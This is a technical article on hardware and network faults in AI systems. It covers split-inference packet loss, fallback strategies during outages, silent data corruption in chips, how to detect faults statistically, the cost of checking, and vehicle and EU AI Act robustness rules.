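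*HALO* (2026) applies a related idea to language models divided among several small devices near the user, rather than between a device and the cloud. Some groups of neurons affect the answer more than others, so accuracy depends on which groups have unreliable connections. When a quarter of the groups could lose packets, HALO's accuracy fell by an average of 0.067%, compared with 2.91% for a method that chose the groups at random. In harsher tests with a Llama 3 model, where more groups lost packets and at higher rates, accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions mostly stayed around 75%, down from 80.7% with a perfect connection.

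These results suggest that a model can still work without a surprising amount of its intermediate data if the missing part is unimportant or the model was trained to handle missing data. Multiple-choice questions may overstate how well the method works, since bit flips degraded written answers more than multiple-choice answers in experiments by Sun and colleagues.

According to *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026), most methods for making a model tolerate packet loss retrain or fine-tune its internal weights, which a customer can't do when the provider keeps the model closed.

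### Choosing a fallback

When the connection fails completely, a system can switch to a local model, reuse an earlier answer or stop safely. The right choice depends on how quickly the situation changes and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

A local model keeps working for as long as the device has power, but it has to fit on the device. *Splitwise* (2025), a study of language models shared between small devices and the cloud, includes a Raspberry Pi with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on the Raspberry Pi, but one with 70 billion takes up 35 gigabytes and is too large. Users would therefore often get weaker answers during a network outage, which is acceptable for drafting an email but less so for medical advice. Developers also have to test the smaller model separately, because it may do badly on tasks that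 the cloud model does well.

A cached answer takes almost no computing and suits common questions whose answers rarely change, such as what a shop's returns policy is. It is a poor choice in an emergency. A robotaxi that relied on a saved map of working traffic lights would have had wrong information about much of San Francisco that afternoon.

A safe stop needs neither a connection nor a second model, and it is usually sensible for one car with room to pull over. It can become dangerous when hundreds of cars stop at once for the same reason, especially in traffic lanes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would ease a capacity shortage, but they couldn't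 reach a car that had lost its connection.

凤凰网科技 reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a self-driving system to handle the situation with its onboard software when communication is unstable or remote help fails. For a car, that means at least being able to leave the traffic lane before it stops. Regulators could test this by disconnecting one car in traffic, and then many at once.

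## Why teams miss these faults

People notice at once when a robotaxi stops in traffic, but a chip or compiler can produce wrong numbers for weeks before anyone finds out. A common explanation is that AI teams focus on their model's performance and overlook the hardware and software it runs on.

The 2015 Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* pointed out that the learning code is only a small part of a working system and that the supporting software and infrastructure are much larger. *The Grand Illusion*, a 2023 study of portability, found that a framework can lose more than 40% of its key functions when developers move it to another type of chip. According to recent surveys, many teams monitor whether their infrastructure is fast and available, but their tools seldom check whether it computes correctly.

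### What teams monitor

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning systems. About 77% monitored their deployed systems. When asked about their priorities, they chose model performance most often (12% of choices), but they also chose response time (11%) and resource use (8%). So they do pay attention to infrastructure, but mainly to its speed and capacity. These measurements can look normal while a GPU multiplies incorrectly, as they did for ByteDance's defective GPUs.

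*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews 94 sources and sorts the monitoring they describe into five layers: data preparation, model inference, agents, serving infrastructure, and the application with its business results. Serving infrastructure got the least attention. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four.

The review lists only one property for serving infrastructure, "operational performance", which includes delays, throughput, error rates, cost and the general health of the machines. Such an error rate normally counts failed requests, so a wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success. Only one source dealt with models on small devices or in vehicles, where there may be no operator nearby to notice a problem.

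Neither study shows how the largest operators work. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents were in teams of ten or fewer, and 39 of the review's 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools, which show what vendors offer rather than how customers use it. The survey of ONNX users by Jajal and colleagues also found that engineers notice many faults in this layer when the symptoms are visible.

### What an average score hides

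Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a fault ruins 0.8% of the answers from a model that normally gets 80% right. A fifth of the ruined answers would have been wrong anyway, so the score falls by at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 percentage points.

A benchmark score varies by chance, because a different set of questions would give a slightly different result. If an engineer tests two versions on n separate questions each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

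√(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy. For a drop d to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the engineer needs

n = 8p(1 − p)/d² = 8 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.0064² ≈ 31,000

questions for each version. Even then, the test would miss the fault about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. An 80% chance of detection takes about 61,000 questions for each version.

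Popular benchmarks are far smaller. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, two standard errors are 3.1 points, so a fault would have to ruin almost 4% of all answers to reach that threshold. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, it would have to ruin 10%.

Engineers can detect the same fault with many fewer questions if they change what they compare:

| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 31,000 per version |
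| The same questions, when healthy runs disagree on 9.8% of them | About 10,000 |
| The same questions, when healthy runs give identical text | About 370 |
| Ten questions to each of 125 servers, when one server gives only wrong answers | 1,250 in total |

Testing both versions on the same questions removes differences in difficulty, so their scores can differ only because of questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. In the GSM8K experiments of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, repeated runs disagreed in this way on up to 9.8% of questions.

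If healthy runs give identical text, a single mismatch reveals the fault. When each question has a 0.8% chance of producing a mismatch, the probability of seeing none in n questions is 0.992^n, which drops below 5% at n = 373.

The last comparison assumes that one broken server produces all of the ruined 0.8%. A healthy server would get ten questions in a row wrong only about once in 10 million tries, so the broken one stands out immediately.

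The blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that the usual hardware checks all work by computing something twice and checking that the results match exactly. Language-model services can't rely on this comparison when they choose tokens at random and their rounding depends on the batch. An engineer can make it possible again by taking a server out of service and sending it fixed batches at temperature zero, but this will miss faults that appear only under real load.

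According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, the most common way to detect problems is an alert triggered when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Looking for problems within subgroups gets much less attention. These subgroups are usually types of data or users, but answers could be grouped by server in the same way. Anthropic blamed its slow diagnosis partly on noisy evaluations. Better statistics would have helped with the noise, but they can't help if the test questions never reach the faulty machine.

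### Why engineers suspect the data or the software

In a survey by Naveed and colleagues, about 70% of respondents had run into problems with a live system. Poor model performance made up 38% of the problems they described, slow responses 25% and infrastructure trouble 14%. Respondents blamed poor performance on changes in the data or in users' behaviour, badly formatted data, unusual cases and unreliable outside services. They blamed infrastructure trouble on overloaded machines, wrong settings, faulty updates and old code. The paper does not list chips that compute incorrectly among the causes.

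This could mean that respondents had encountered defective chips without recognising them, but it would also be expected if they had encountered almost none. If each of the 91 respondents used eight AI chips, and one chip in 1,000 is defective, the group would have had an average of 0.7 defective chips in total. A small team is therefore right to suspect its data first.

The same habit does more harm in a large cluster, which almost certainly contains a defective chip. *SDCs in the Wild* describes engineers who spent weeks ruling out software explanations. In the survey, 83% of respondents said they usually find and fix a problem within five days. A team used to that pace may well give up on a hardware fault or work around it before finding the cause.

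The usual remedies can also hide a bad chip. When a model's performance drops, respondents retrain it, adjust its settings or go back to an earlier version. None of these repairs a chip, but restarting the model may move it to another server. The problem then disappears for that team, while the defective chip runs the next job.

### Who is responsible for a wrong number

In the same survey, 44% of deployments ran on managed cloud infrastructure, 19% used AI services through an API, and only 12% ran on the team's own servers. API customers see only the answers, so they can't find out which chip produced a bad one or repeat the computation on a different chip.

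Even among the companies behind the system, the knowledge needed to diagnose these faults is divided. The chip maker understands the circuits, the cloud company has the machine's history, the framework's developers know the kernels, and the model team can tell when an answer looks wrong. Anthropic's engineers traced the company's token-selection fault to one operation, but they had to work with Google's compiler engineers on repairing the compiler. Even when two companies cooperate, they may not agree that a fault exists. Google sent some defective chips back to their vendors, who could not reproduce the errors.

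Meta divides its defences along the same lines, and data-centre staff can apply some of them alone. In "reductive triage", for example, they rerun a short piece of training on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they find the one producing NaN values. If each round halves the group, finding one faulty machine among 1,024 takes ten rounds.

However, triage depends on the fault recurring. Suppose it appears in only half of the test runs that include the defective machine. Engineers would then choose the wrong half of the machines in a quarter of the rounds, and would get all ten rounds right only about 6% of the time. Repeating each round improves the odds but keeps the cluster from useful training for longer.

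Meta's stronger methods need help from the people who write the training program. One of them uses spare "shadow" machines to repeat randomly chosen training steps. If a shadow's result differs from the original machine's, training stops, then continues with replacements for both machines while engineers investigate them. Meta says this requires significant changes to the training algorithm, more hardware and more data movement. A cloud company that rents out GPUs can't make such changes to a customer's program.

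Teams seem to miss these faults more because responsibility is split than because they lack interest. Meta, which designs chips, runs data centres, maintains PyTorch and trains models, has some of the most developed defences. Few other organisations control all of those layers.

### When checking pays for itself

Protection slows a system down or takes up hardware that could do other work. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often corruption happens, and according to a post on Computer Architecture Today, these decisions will be hard until someone establishes reliable bounds on that rate.

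ByteDance's experience allows a rough calculation. Its AEGIS detector slowed training by 0.86% and caught 18 corruptions in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.94 million. The cost of each corruption found was therefore about

0.0086 × 1,940,000 ≈ 16,700 GPU-hours

For a job on 10,000 GPUs, this is 1.7 hours of the job's time. Only three of the 18 corruptions caused a visible failure. If the other 15 did no harm, AEGIS would break even at ten hours lost per visible failure. A loss of that size seems likely, given how long diagnosis can take without such a tool. Running everything twice would be much harder to justify, because it would take more than eight days of the job's time for each corruption.

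For a team with one eight-GPU server, 16,700 GPU-hours is 87 days of computing, which is longer than many of its jobs would take. Skipping the detector can be careless in a large company, but this team would do better to skip it and rerun the rare job that goes wrong.

Monitoring also takes people's time. Among the third of respondents who described their difficulties to Naveed and colleagues, the most common complaint, made by 40%, was the extra work and cost, including false alarms that lead engineers to ignore alerts. Another 31% mentioned trouble setting up the tools. A hardware check that raises many false alarms would add to both problems.

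### Why ignoring them can be reasonable

For many uses, hardware errors are negligible compared with the model's own mistakes. Google's median defective AI chip produced a wrong output about once every 1,100 hours. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and errs at that rate, a fleet would average one wrong output per 1.1 million chip-hours. A request that takes ten seconds on one chip would then have about a 1 in 400 million chance of being affected.

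A model that is right 80% of the time makes 80 million mistakes in 400 million requests. Some defective chips fail far more often than the median, but even if the true average were 1,000 times the median, the model's mistakes would outnumber the hardware's by 80,000 to one. Many of the hardware errors would also be masked.

Large operators also pay attention to the problem. Meta noticed frequent faults in its fleet in 2016, expanded its detection of silent corruption in 2018 and had detection built into its accelerators by 2020. It has since paid for outside research through five awards of its own in 2022 and then six more funded jointly with other companies.

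Experts disagree about how much harm the remaining errors do. Meta says that training can absorb only a limited subset of silent corruptions and that its natural resilience is inadequate in most realistic cases, but gives no figures. Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest less harm, since 88 of the 90 models they fine-tuned on faulty servers were about as accurate as normal. However, Meta trains much larger models on many more chips. In the abstract of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale, NVIDIA calls the effect on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood", which seems the safest summary.

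The comparison with a model's own mistakes doesn't hold for customers whose requests are handled by one badly defective server, because they may get wrong answers all day. The comparison is also weak for cars and medical devices. Their designers can add safeguards against the mistakes they know the model makes, but a hardware error may be of a kind the model never produced in testing.

### Industry guidance and vehicle standards

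The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has a working group on silent corruption. OCP's *Computing's Hidden Menace* lists the working group's main members as Meta, Google, Intel, Arm, AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so it includes both chip makers and companies that run the chips.

In 2025, OCP published the white paper *Silent Data Corruption in AI*. It is guidance that no company has to follow, and it devotes a section to open research questions. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, several conditions make corruption more likely. Smaller transistors have less margin for error, aggressive voltage and clock settings leave signals less time to arrive, heavy computing makes the power supply noisier, and wear gradually slows the circuits. Several of these can combine in an AI chip that runs close to its limits,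 and the resulting error may pass through several layers of software before it shows.

The article promotes the products of proteanTecs, which builds sensors into chips. The sensors measure how much time a signal has to spare before the next clock tick. When that margin gets too small, the system can raise the voltage or slow the clock before an error occurs. This could catch wear earlier than periodic tests do, but the article gives no detection rate, and the sensors would give no such warning before a particle strike.

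Car makers follow stricter rules. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers both random hardware failures and systematic ones, which come from mistakes in design or development. At its strictest level, the target is fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation.

The rough ground-level estimate for Google's Trillium chip illustrates how demanding this is. One silent corruption in 1,200 years is about 100 per billion hours, so a car maker using a similar chip would have to show that at least nine in ten corruptions are either harmless or caught by the car. Trillium is built for data centres, but the same reasoning explains why designers of vehicle chips duplicate circuits despite the expense.

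ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", where the model isn't good enough at its task even though everything works as designed. A wrong padding setting from a model conversion would be a systematic error, so a manufacturer who follows the document can't treat model accuracy as all of AI safety.

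### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article covers soft errors, defective chips and lost connections without naming them, but it sets no maximum fault rate and doesn't require any particular test.

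Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't require them to name the chip, inference engine or number format used to measure it, but in tests by Pape and colleagues, one model's score differed by more than 16 points between engines. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many published model reports and benchmarks include these details.

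Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it encounters certain anomalies. This suits a lost connection or a crash, but silent corruption won't trigger the interruption unless a separate check detects it. The robustness guideline from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has separate chapters on resistance to errors and on redundancy and backup plans.

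None of this is in force yet. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them:

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and such products themselves (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws for those products, so a robotaxi would come under vehicle law. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not have covered Anthropic's 2025 faults unless a customer had built Claude into a high-risk system.

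Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether moving an unchanged model to a different kind of chip counts as a significant design change.
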